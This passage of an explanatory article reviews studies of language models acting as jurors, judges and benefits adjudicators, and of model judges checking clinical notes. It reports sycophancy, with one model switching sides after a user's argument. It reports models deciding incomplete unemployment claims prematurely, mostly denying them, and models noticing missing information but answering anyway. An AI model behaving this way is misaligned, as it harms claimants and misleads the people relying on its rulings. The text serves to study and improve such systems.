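| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | −0.11 |
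| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.8% | 14.3% | 73.4% | −0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.59 |
| Average of 20 models | 11.7% | 12.3% | 76.0% | −0.11 |

Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average when the case included the defendant's statement. Wu compares the high share of unchanged votes with research suggesting that most human jurors form a view early and keep it. The comparison is loose because the models judged the version with the statement as a new case, with no earlier verdict to keep.

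Wu calls the defendants' statements a "double-edged sword" because they helped some defendants and hurt others. One woman, charged over a hidden murder weapon, explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. A Gemini 3 Flash juror that had voted guilty without the statement accepted this explanation and acquitted her. Some Claude Sonnet 4.6 jurors convicted defendants they had acquitted without the statements, because they found the statements inconsistent. Other jurors took remorse as an implied admission.

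The study doesn't report how often a juror's vote changed when it received the identical text again. This matters because the cases are deliberately close. On average, the most common verdict in a case drew only 64.5% of the votes across all models, jurors and versions, and a model may change many such votes even when the text stays the same. Averaged over 20 models, the changed votes split almost evenly between milder and harsher verdicts, as random changes would. But the split doesn't prove that the statements had no effect, since they could also produce it by helping in some cases and hurting in others.

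The models whose verdicts shifted mostly in one direction are better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash softened nearly three times as many verdicts as it hardened, while Claude Opus 4.6 clearly hardened more than it softened. Even for these models, the statement may not be the only cause, because the prompt that included it also told jurors to "especially consider" it and mentioned remorse.

### The bottle and the apology

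In JuryBench's sample case, a woman killed her partner with a single stab during a fight in her apartment. The record includes accounts from neighbours who heard the argument, her fingerprints on the knife, and earlier text-message threats that seem to come from him. In her statement, she says that she is a mother, that she was terrified, that she is sorry beyond words, and that he "came at me with a bottle".

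The bottle appears nowhere in the case background or the evidence. Wu's instructions told the reviewing lawyer that statements should not introduce decisive new facts, but self-defence depends on whether the partner was attacking her. A juror who acquits after reading about the bottle may have been too trusting, but has believed new testimony rather than simply given in to tone. Her terror is also relevant, since self-defence depends partly on what she feared. Her being a mother is irrelevant unless it explains whom she was afraid for.

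In the trials that JuryBench imitates, jurors decide guilt and judges decide the sentence, and remorse normally matters only to the sentence. So when a DeepSeek juror praises a "remorseful and logical" speech and picks a lesser charge, the remorse has probably influenced the wrong decision. The jurors who held remorse against a defendant may have had a better reason, if the defendant's words conceded something in dispute. A sound juror should count "I am sorry that I hit him first" against the defendant because it concedes a great deal, while "I am sorry that he died" concedes nothing in dispute.

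To find out which element moved votes, Wu had an expert rate each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional pull ($p$) and for remorse ($q$), and then fitted for each model

$$SE = \alpha + \beta_1 z(p) + \beta_2 z(q) + \beta_3 z(M),$$

where $z$ puts the measures on a common scale and $M$ is high when the juror's politics suit the defendant's background. Emotional pull went with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models. Remorse did so in a minority, and in half of the models it had no clear effect. Background fit was the most consistent influence, in that a statement helped more when the juror was likely to identify with the speaker. But the prompt had told the models that their role "may affect your decision", so this result partly measures how well they followed the instruction.

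The regression equation has no term for new facts. A description of an attack with a bottle is likely to be both moving and exculpatory, but the regression would attribute its whole effect to emotion. A cleaner test would report the bottle attack in neutral language in one version, and add the terror and the apology in two others.

Twelve Americans without legal training also judged 25 of the cases, before and after reading the statements. Their verdicts became milder 13% of the time and harsher 17% of the time. Participants usually gave harsher verdicts because they, like the models, treated remorse as evidence of guilt, and milder ones because they accepted the defendant's justification.

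An earlier experiment did vary sympathy separately from the law. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously put to 31 US federal judges. The versions differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. The judges responded modestly to sympathy ("at the margins", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*) and not to precedent. The experiment covered only one case and one model from 2024. The sympathy also came from the description of the defendant, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would treat a defendant's own plea.

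### The same legal question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found an element of chance in how models decide hard legal questions, which reminded them of a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 change the names and summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side. They then put each question to three models 20 times, with identical text and the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero.

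Over repeated runs of the same questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each party at least once on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The model o1, whose temperature users can't lower, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert compared contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same interests differently from one run to the next.

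Like the three-run figures for the Reddit posts, these percentages overstate the noise floor. Two answers to the same question differ 10% of the time if its answers split 19 to 1, and 53% of the time if they split 10 to 10. GPT-4o's noise floor on these questions is therefore between 4 and 23%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is between 1 and 6%. GPT-4o's is probably in the lower half of its range, because many of its unstable questions got nearly unanimous answers.

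Those models all date from 2024, but the problem has persisted since then. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in court judgments, again at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Two runs each found roughly 80 issues, of which 63 were common to both. The model was reading judgments rather than deciding cases. The most useful later measurement for verdicts comes from a study of lawyers' arguments.

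### Why a fair judge has to be persuadable

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, start from the principle that a decision-maker must hear both parties. A judge does not give a party a fair hearing if nothing it says could change the outcome. An older, practical reason for the principle is that someone who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. But a judge who always sides with the better speaker also fails, because the state appoints judges to exercise their own judgment, and a case should not depend on which side found the more skilful lawyer.

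Suttle and Lillis chose 15 hard legal questions, because a competent judge should answer an easy one correctly whatever the lawyers argue. All 15 came from appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides as advocates. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model set to different amounts of reasoning, then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

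Each advocate appeared on a random side. If a judge ignored the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time, so the departure from half measures persuasion:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins in $n$ trials. An advocate that wins 75 trials out of 100 gives $p_2 = 0.25$.

All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, $p_2$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won 58 to 70% of the time. The lower end slightly overstates the advocates' influence, because the formula counts any departure from an even split. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score around 0.04 by chance. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

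Suppose the stronger advocate wins a share $f$ of disputes whichever side it takes, and the rest divide evenly. Its win rate is then $f + (1-f)/2$, so $f = 2p_2$, where $p_2$ is the win rate minus one half. For the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 3.1, a win rate of 90% means that the advocate, rather than the side, determines the winner in about four disputes out of five. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share is about one in three.

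The next table lists these win rates with three other measurements. The noise floor is estimated from how often each judge gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. If that share averages $c$, two identical submissions should produce different answers at a rate between $1-c$ and $2c(1-c)$. The last two columns show how often the verdict changed when the parties swapped places, and how often it changed when the judge saw a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, against the judge's first answer.

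| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Noise floor (estimated) | Parties swapped | Lone opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 3–6% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 8–15% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 7–13% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, non-reasoning | 90% | 8–15% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 6–11% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 28–40% | 58% | 82% |

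Instability can't explain the win rates in the first column. Random answers would give each advocate half of the cases, so noise pulls a win rate towards 50% and, if anything, makes persuasion look weaker. Instability matters much more for the other columns. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the parties affects verdicts well beyond ordinary inconsistency. That looks right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11% is no higher than its estimated floor. The floor is approximate, since a judge may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to weigh.

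GPT-5 nano apparently couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one, so its win rate, the lowest in the table, doesn't show that it was the most independent judge. It changed its verdict in more than half of the trials when the parties swapped places, and a lone argument usually reversed its verdict.

The three large commercial models in the first rows, by contrast, changed few of their verdicts when given a strong argument with no reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed no more than chance would predict. But when a weak argument opposed the strong one, the stronger advocate decided between a third and a half of the disputes. A poor argument may therefore harm a side more than no argument. Perhaps these models generate a side's points themselves when it has no advocate but rely on the advocate when it has one, though Suttle and Lillis did not test this explanation.

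The effect of an argument also depends on the setting. When Suttle and Lillis showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its own earlier answer, followed by a user's argument for the other party, the model changed sides in 55% of trials instead of 11%. They attribute the increase to sycophancy. Under the same treatment, GPT-5.1 changed sides slightly less often, in 11% of trials instead of 17%.

### What the stronger advocates did

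One advocate can beat another by finding a better point or by putting the same point better. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates argue against itself, with only one side given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Its win rate ranged from 51 to 68%, and only the highest figure was statistically significant on its own. Content therefore has some effect on who wins. The effect may be small because the advocates had already found most of the real arguments without the summary, in which case the test understates how much content matters.

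The number of arguments had no consistent effect. The side with more arguments won 59% of the time when the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B was the judge, but only 43 to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro was. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This may be because lawyers with a weak case resort to arguments about purpose, as Suttle and Lillis point out. The labels for the type of argument are also unreliable, since the model that assigned them agreed with the reference label for the main argument only half of the time.

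Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side. Both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive, as did the model judges. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did, which suggests that the models respond to something the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for assessing the model judges.

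### How much movement is too much?

Suttle and Lillis decline to say how persuadable a judge should be, calling it a political question. They have no figures for experienced human judges, who might also favour the better advocate in most hard cases. A win rate alone would not settle the question, because advocates can reach the same rate through good reasons or through style.

It is better to distinguish warranted changes of verdict from unwarranted ones. Suppose the owner of the 212 deleted files had told the company's agent "these look useful", and the parties disagree about whether that was a request to keep them. An adjudicator may properly change its verdict when one side points to an earlier decision that treated similar words as a request. There is no obvious upper limit on how many verdicts a new and relevant point like that should change. If the company's lawyer submits the same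 points in a clumsy draft and then in a polished one, the verdict should change no more often than it does when the same draft is submitted twice.

The published experiments come close to this test but don't run it. A tester could have GPT-5.1 rewrite GPT-4o's arguments, ask a lawyer to confirm that the rewrite added no new points, and give both versions to the same judge. Any advantage the rewritten version had would be undue influence. Easy cases would provide a second check, because even a good argument should not change those verdicts.

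## Unemployment claims with a necessary fact withheld

The lawyers in Suttle and Lillis's experiment argued about facts that the judge already had, but many real decisions are held up because nobody has established what happened. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, so the official deciding a claim has to find out why the job ended. The claimant and the employer may each supply only part of the answer.

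Deciding too early can do serious damage. Afane and colleagues cite Michigan, whose automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud on inadequate evidence. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. To test whether language models also decide on inadequate evidence, the team worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which let them use its internal guide for adjudicators. The guide specifies which facts an adjudicator must establish for each kind of claim and when to ask for more information.

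Earlier legal benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) couldn't reveal this fault. LegalBench, CaseHOLD and the tax-law test SARA, among others, were built on the assumption that each question contains enough information to answer it, so they don't penalize a model that never defers. The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which stored rules as decision trees, did defer when a required fact was missing. They failed mainly because experts had to translate every statute by hand and the systems couldn't adapt when the law changed.

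### Removing one to four facts

The Colorado benchmark has 250 questions on topics such as resignation, dismissal for misconduct and availability for work. Of these, 111 include every fact needed for a definite answer, such as "eligible" or "ineligible". Afane and colleagues made the other 139 by taking complete scenarios and withholding one to four facts that the decision depends on, so the right answer is "inconclusive".

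One example concerns a worker dismissed for using a non-prescribed drug at work, under a rule with five requirements. When the account covered all five, the models reached the correct decision. When it left one out, standard models still issued a decision. In terms of the four-version test, the benchmark compares full and cut accounts, both in neutral wording.

### A pay cut from $35 to $25

In another case, the employer cut a claimant's hourly rate from $35 to $25, and the claimant quit on 15 May, within a week of the cut taking effect. The employer said the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The going rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38 an hour. Is the claimant eligible?

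| What the rule requires | What the account states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was unreasonable | A permanent cut of $10 an hour, attributed to the budget, to $7 below the bottom of the local range | Whether the cut applied to all workers of the same class or only to this one, whether the others accepted it, economic conditions, and details of the employer's finances |
| The claimant objected and did not accept the new terms | The claimant quit within a week | Whether the claimant ever objected |

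The information gap $G$, the set of requirements that the stated facts do not support, has two members here:

$$G = \{\text{the cut was unreasonable},\ \text{the claimant objected}\}.$$

Because $G$ isn't empty, the adjudicator should defer and ask about both.

The gap about reasonableness is debatable. A cut of 29%, to well below the local rate, looks unreasonable no matter who else received it. But under the guide, the adjudicator "shall consider" how the employer treated other workers, and Afane's team count a missing mandatory factor as a gap. The missing objection is the clearer problem. Leaving within a week suggests the claimant refused the new rate, but someone who said nothing about the pay and left for a job already lined up could give the same account.

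### Definite answers to incomplete claims

Afane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. They gave each system the relevant Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance with every question.

| System | Correct on complete cases | Correct on inconclusive cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
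| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | 44% |

The average score on inconclusive cases was about 15%. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56% overall, more than any of the four.

The models were worse at detecting omissions when fewer facts were missing. With one fact missing, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred only 7% of the time. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases with four facts missing, but almost all the other scores on incomplete cases were below 35%. The cases with one missing fact are the most relevant to one-sided accounts, because a party may need to hide only one fact.

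When Sonnet 4.5 decided prematurely, it usually ruled against the claimant. It denied 94 of the 139 incomplete claims (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. It deferred on 8%, so it apparently approved about a quarter. The denials suggest that the model treated unmentioned requirements as unmet. That could be defensible at the end of a process that required the claimant to prove every point, but not while the adjudicator can still ask for the missing fact. A wrongful denial leaves someone without income, and a wrongful approval can leave them in debt when the agency reclaims the money.

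The prompt probably contributed to these results, because it asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't mention that a case might be inconclusive. Forced-choice labels had a similar effect on the Reddit disputes, where models almost never asked for more information. The 15% therefore applies when someone simply asks for a ruling, and the models may do better when told they can defer. The three models date from late 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on later ones.

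### Why urging caution backfires

Afane and colleagues then added detailed instructions to name any missing critical facts and not to assume anything unstated. These instructions made GPT 5.2 defer on claims it could have decided. They raised Sonnet 4.5's score on inconclusive cases from 8% to 44% and Gemini 3's from 15% to 65%, both well below GPT 5.2's 90%.

Afane and colleagues describe a general trade-off between deciding and deferring, but their evidence for it comes almost entirely from GPT 5.2. GPT 5.2's score fell by 17 points on complete cases, while Gemini 3's fell by only 2 and Sonnet 4.5's rose by 6. The further prompting experiments, which used only GPT 5.2, combined the detailed instructions with five established techniques for improving a model's reasoning, such as having it write out its steps, explore several lines of thought or criticise its own draft.

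| GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases |
|---|---|---|
| No added technique | 68% | 90% |
| Five reasoning techniques | 76–87% | 49–64% |
| The same five, told to look for gaps | 50–74% | 84–96% |

The techniques made GPT 5.2 decide more often, which raised its score on complete cases but lowered it by at least 26 points on incomplete ones. Perhaps longer reasoning gives a model more chances to justify a decision despite a missing fact. When told to look for missing facts, GPT 5.2 returned to deferring, but also to being overly cautious. The version that explored several lines of thought deferred on 96% of incomplete cases but got only 53% of complete ones right.

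A likely reason is that every account leaves something out, so a model told to look for missing information will always find some. Without a list of what the rule requires, the model can't easily tell which missing facts affect the outcome. Even in the detailed instructions, Afane's team had to tell the models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, because these routine checks would otherwise have got in the way of the question each case was meant to test.

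### A checklist before the verdict

Their own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the model identify the facts it needs before it decides. It divides the work among agents, which are separate calls to a model, each with its own instructions.

1. A retrieval step copies out the passages of statute, guidance and case law that bear on the question, without drawing any conclusions.
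2. The first agent turns those passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from case law.
3. The second agent compares each item with the account. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting words, or marks it as unaddressed. It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical or doesn't apply to this case.
4. The third agent reviews this work and can overrule it. It asks whether a missing fact follows reasonably from the stated ones, and whether it could change the outcome.
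5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs.

The pay cut example shows how a checklist can prevent both kinds of error. According to the guide, losing overtime or extra pay for unsocial shifts also doesn't usually make a cut unreasonable. The account doesn't mention overtime, and a merely cautious model might respond with a question about it. The second agent should mark overtime as irrelevant, because the employer cut the basic hourly rate. It should mark the objection item as unaddressed, and the third agent would then assess whether quitting within a week is enough to imply an objection.

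SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, got 89% of all cases right, with the same accuracy on complete and inconclusive ones. It deferred correctly in 83 to 100% of incomplete cases, depending on how many facts were missing.

Much of that improvement doesn't require three agents. Sonnet 4.5 deferred correctly on 8% of incomplete cases with the ordinary prompt and 44% with detailed instructions. A single agent that built the checklist, checked the facts and reviewed the result in one pass deferred correctly on 75%, and splitting the work among three agents raised this to 89%. An agency that can't afford several model calls per claim could still get most of the benefit. Overall accuracy was 84% with fixed prompts and 89% with new prompts written for each question, a difference that could be due to chance.

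### Rules without a list, and facts nobody chose to hide

SPEC needs a rule that someone can break down into requirements. This is easy for the company's rule on deleting files and for much of unemployment law, although terms such as "good cause" still need interpretation. No official guide covers a quarrel over a cup of tea, so even if a model wrote its own checklist, nobody could say with authority which omissions were critical.

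The system can also check only the requirements it retrieves. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested whether models notice when they haven't been given all the relevant law. It took questions from Korean legal consultations and supplied all, some or none of the statutory provisions needed to answer them. The model had to pick the missing provision from a list or say that it needed nothing more. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, was right 97% of the time with all the provisions, 76% with none and 65% with some. As in Colorado, the nearly complete cases were the hardest. The scores on incomplete cases were much higher than Colorado's 15%, but the missing provision was one of the four options the model could choose from. All 279 questions also came from just 22 consultations.

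The 89% may also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the same team designed both the method and the benchmark, drawing on the same guide. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real claims are messier than those in the benchmark, with vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed.

The benchmark's main limitation as evidence about one-sided accounts is that the researchers, rather than a claimant, chose what to remove. A claimant who had accepted the lower rate in writing, and later quit over something else, would have a reason to leave out the acceptance. SPEC should handle that omission well, because its checklist includes the objection whether or not anything in the account suggests one. But a claimant would also choose wording that helped their case. The second agent might quote "I quit in disgust at their insulting offer" as proof of an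 objection, though it doesn't show whether the claimant told the employer they objected. The benchmark has no versions with slanted wording, so it can't show how often the agent would make this mistake.

The proportion of incomplete cases affects the comparison too. Afane and colleagues cite Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, for the finding that real adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. They infer that SPEC's advantage over other methods would be even greater in practice. If $c$ is a system's accuracy on complete cases and $d$ its accuracy on incomplete ones, its overall accuracy at that rate would be

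$$0.13c + 0.87d.$$

Sonnet 4.5 with the ordinary prompt would score 18%, so the inference is right for comparisons with ordinary prompts. But SPEC would still score 89%, while GPT 5.2 would score 87% with detailed instructions and 90% in its most cautious version. A program that always deferred would score 87% without reading anything. SPEC's advantage over the cautious prompts is that it decides the claims that are ready for a decision, and overall accuracy would not show this when few claims are ready.

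### Accounts by people without lawyers

Many people leave out facts because they don't know what the law requires. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that this makes legal benchmarks a poor guide to how well models will serve people without lawyers. Benchmark questions come with the relevant facts already selected and ordered, which is normally a lawyer's job. The scores therefore measure an upper bound on performance, but people who represent themselves need to know the lower bound.

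About three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained of submissions that omitted important information or buried it in a confusing narrative. They also cite an experiment with a mock online court, in which lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts. The lay people were generally less effective at reporting the legally relevant details, though some did well and some lawyers did poorly.

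Suppose the claimant with the pay cut had emailed a manager to protest but didn't mention the email, thinking that only the size of the cut mattered. The omission harms only the claimant and, unlike a deliberate silence, isn't evidence that the claimant has something to hide. A model with Sonnet 4.5's tendency to deny incomplete claims would probably refuse benefits to someone who was entitled to them. Asking whether the claimant had objected would be enough to prevent that.

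In their own experiment, Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions and gave them to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy generally fell, but Lou and Shin don't draw firm conclusions from so small a test. The experiment didn't test omission, so the Colorado results are better evidence about missing facts, although experts wrote those accounts too. A lay claimant might leave out the same fact in a three-page account that is mostly about an unpleasant manager, and a model could find the gap harder to detect there.

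A good lawyer asks questions to fill the gaps in a client's story, and models may be worse at this than at recording what the client tells them. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models in multi-turn legal consultations that end with a written memo. One model, GLM-5.1, included 77% of the relevant facts in its memos but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking follow-up or verification questions specific to the case. That makes it a poor fit for clients who don't know which facts to mention, though it might be good enough for those who volunteer everything.

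### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A premature decision doesn't always mean that the model overlooked the gap. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can check whether the working mentions that something is missing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, had another model do this for questions that lacked necessary information, most of them in mathematics, science or medicine. A model's deferral rate is then

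$$P(\text{defers}) = P(\text{detects the gap}) \times P(\text{defers} \mid \text{detects the gap}).$$

A Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters mentioned the missing fact in 52.9% of cases and did not go on to answer in 40.0% of those, or about 21% of all cases. In the rest of the cases where it mentioned the missing fact, it answered anyway. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* similarly mentioned opposing evidence and then gave a verdict anyway.

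*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed no more than about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what information was missing. They often kept reasoning anyway and guessed the missing fact, for example by assuming a typical number of students on a campus. In an unemployment claim, the equivalent would be assuming that a worker who quit over pay had complained first.

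This happened even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The gap between accuracy on answerable questions and ability to defer on unanswerable ones was much larger for the reasoning models than for versions of the same models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning training. That would fit with GPT 5.2 deferring less often when Afane's team added reasoning techniques, but the models in Tsvilodub's comparison were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

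### Training a model to stop

Gu and colleagues tried to correct this fault with a training method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first judge whether it has enough information and write "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must say what is missing instead of answering. The model first learned this format from 1,091 examples, then trained on a mixture of complete and incomplete questions, mostly mathematical. It earned points for deferring when information was missing and for answering correctly when it wasn't. It lost a point for deferring on a complete question, which discouraged it from deferring every time.

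| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, before → after | Qwen3 30B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the gap | 45.3% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 72.9% |
| Deferred on incomplete questions | 18.6% → 88.5% | 21.1% → 72.4% |
| Answered complete questions correctly | 91.8% → 86.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| Failed to answer complete questions | 0% → 7.6% | 0% → 5.3% |

After training, both models deferred more than 99% of the time once they had detected a gap. The format requires a model to stop as soon as it has written "unanswerable", so the overall deferral rates are more informative. Those rates improved greatly, but accuracy on complete questions fell by 4 to 5 points.

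For Qwen3, though, most of the improvement didn't require training. Telling it to check for missing information before answering raised detection to 72.8% and deferral to 65.8%. Training added nearly 7 points to the deferral rate but almost nothing to detection, and the trained model still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions because it didn't detect that anything was missing. The DeepSeek model gained much more from training, since with the instruction alone it deferred only 52.7% of the time.

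Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continued after the model had identified a gap. The penalty raised correct deferrals by roughly 15 to 18 points (they give both figures) and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points.

Missing facts in a legal account may be harder to detect than missing numbers in a sum, because a model can write a fluent ruling on the pay cut without knowing whether the claimant objected, whereas it can't complete a sum without the numbers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for legal questions. Reward models score candidate answers so that other models can learn from the scores. These were meant to prefer a refusal to an unsupported answer when the supplied legal passages didn't contain the answer, and otherwise to prefer the better-supported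 of two answers. The share of correct choices made by one model with 8 billion parameters rose from 59.3% to 84.9%.

Most of that gain depended on correcting for the length of the training examples. Refusals are usually short, so a scorer can learn to react to length instead of to missing support. When Franzone and colleagues trained without this correction, the model reached only 66.0%. Their test also measures which of two answers the model rates higher, and a model that rates the better answer higher may not write it unprompted.

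None of these three teams tested its trained models on the Colorado claims. Testing them on those claims, with and without SPEC's checklist, would show whether deferring, learned mostly from incomplete math problems, carries over to claims where someone forgot to mention a fact such as an email.

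## Judges asked to notice what a text leaves out

A model can check a stated fact by finding the matching passage in a source, but when a fact is missing there is no statement to check, so the model has to work out what the text should contain and then look for each item. In the unemployment claims, a legal rule supplied that list. Most texts come without such a rule, so the model must produce the list itself.

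In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) connect this difficulty to attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, because a gap contains no words to attend to. They cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models compared a document with an edited copy. The models found most of the inserted passages, but their scores were 57% lower on average for deleted ones. Much of that loss disappeared when the testers put a marker wherever they had cut something. Markers can't be added to a real account in this way, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

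### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Some doctors use AI programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual check is a second model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

To test such judges, Fox and colleagues used models to list the facts in each transcript and to repair a note until it matched the list. They then made copies with one flaw each. Of these, 293 were missing a fact and 202 had something added or altered. The team also used 112 clean notes for comparison. Facts were hard to remove because about a third of them appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer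 read naturally.

They built eight simple judges from one GPT-family model, which answered without extended reasoning. The designs varied in whether the judge had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. One measure of success is how often a judge scores the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counting half:

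$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}}).$$

Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts.

In practice a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. Without one, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be chance. The yes-or-no designs that checked completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

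Rewording the instructions helped a little. Fox and colleagues already used a judge in production whose instructions said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection, which was 13% without it. Replacing the line with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%.

These figures come from one model that could do little reasoning before answering. A Gemini-family judge that was given the same prompt as one of the eight designs, but also reasoned before answering, caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite, as a loose comparison, a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

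### Checking the facts one at a time

The method that worked better replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones.

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how important each remaining fact is.
3. The judge checks each fact against the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
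4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Fox and colleagues also tested a prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that tells the model to list the facts and check them in one answer. It worked only when the model had room to reason.

| Judge | Incomplete notes flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge using a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best whole-note judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
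| Production judge told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Fact-by-fact procedure | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught 59% of omissions of critical facts, and the procedure caught 40%. However, the single prompt returns only a score, while the procedure names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin.

A list of facts helps a judge more when the judge gives a separate verdict on each one. When Fox and colleagues gave a whole-note judge a ready-made list but still asked for one overall score, $D$ rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an overall score. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and incomplete notes covered 92.9%. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a cut-off on the share of facts covered caught 7.6% of the incomplete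 notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. A model adjudicator likewise needs to check each operative fact separately.

Even the better methods miss most omissions, so a pass from them is weak evidence that a text is complete. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the rates in the table, the fact-by-fact procedure would flag about 49 of those and 22 of the 800 complete notes, so most of its flags would be right. But 151 of the 929 notes it passed would still be incomplete, or 16%, compared with 20% before the check.

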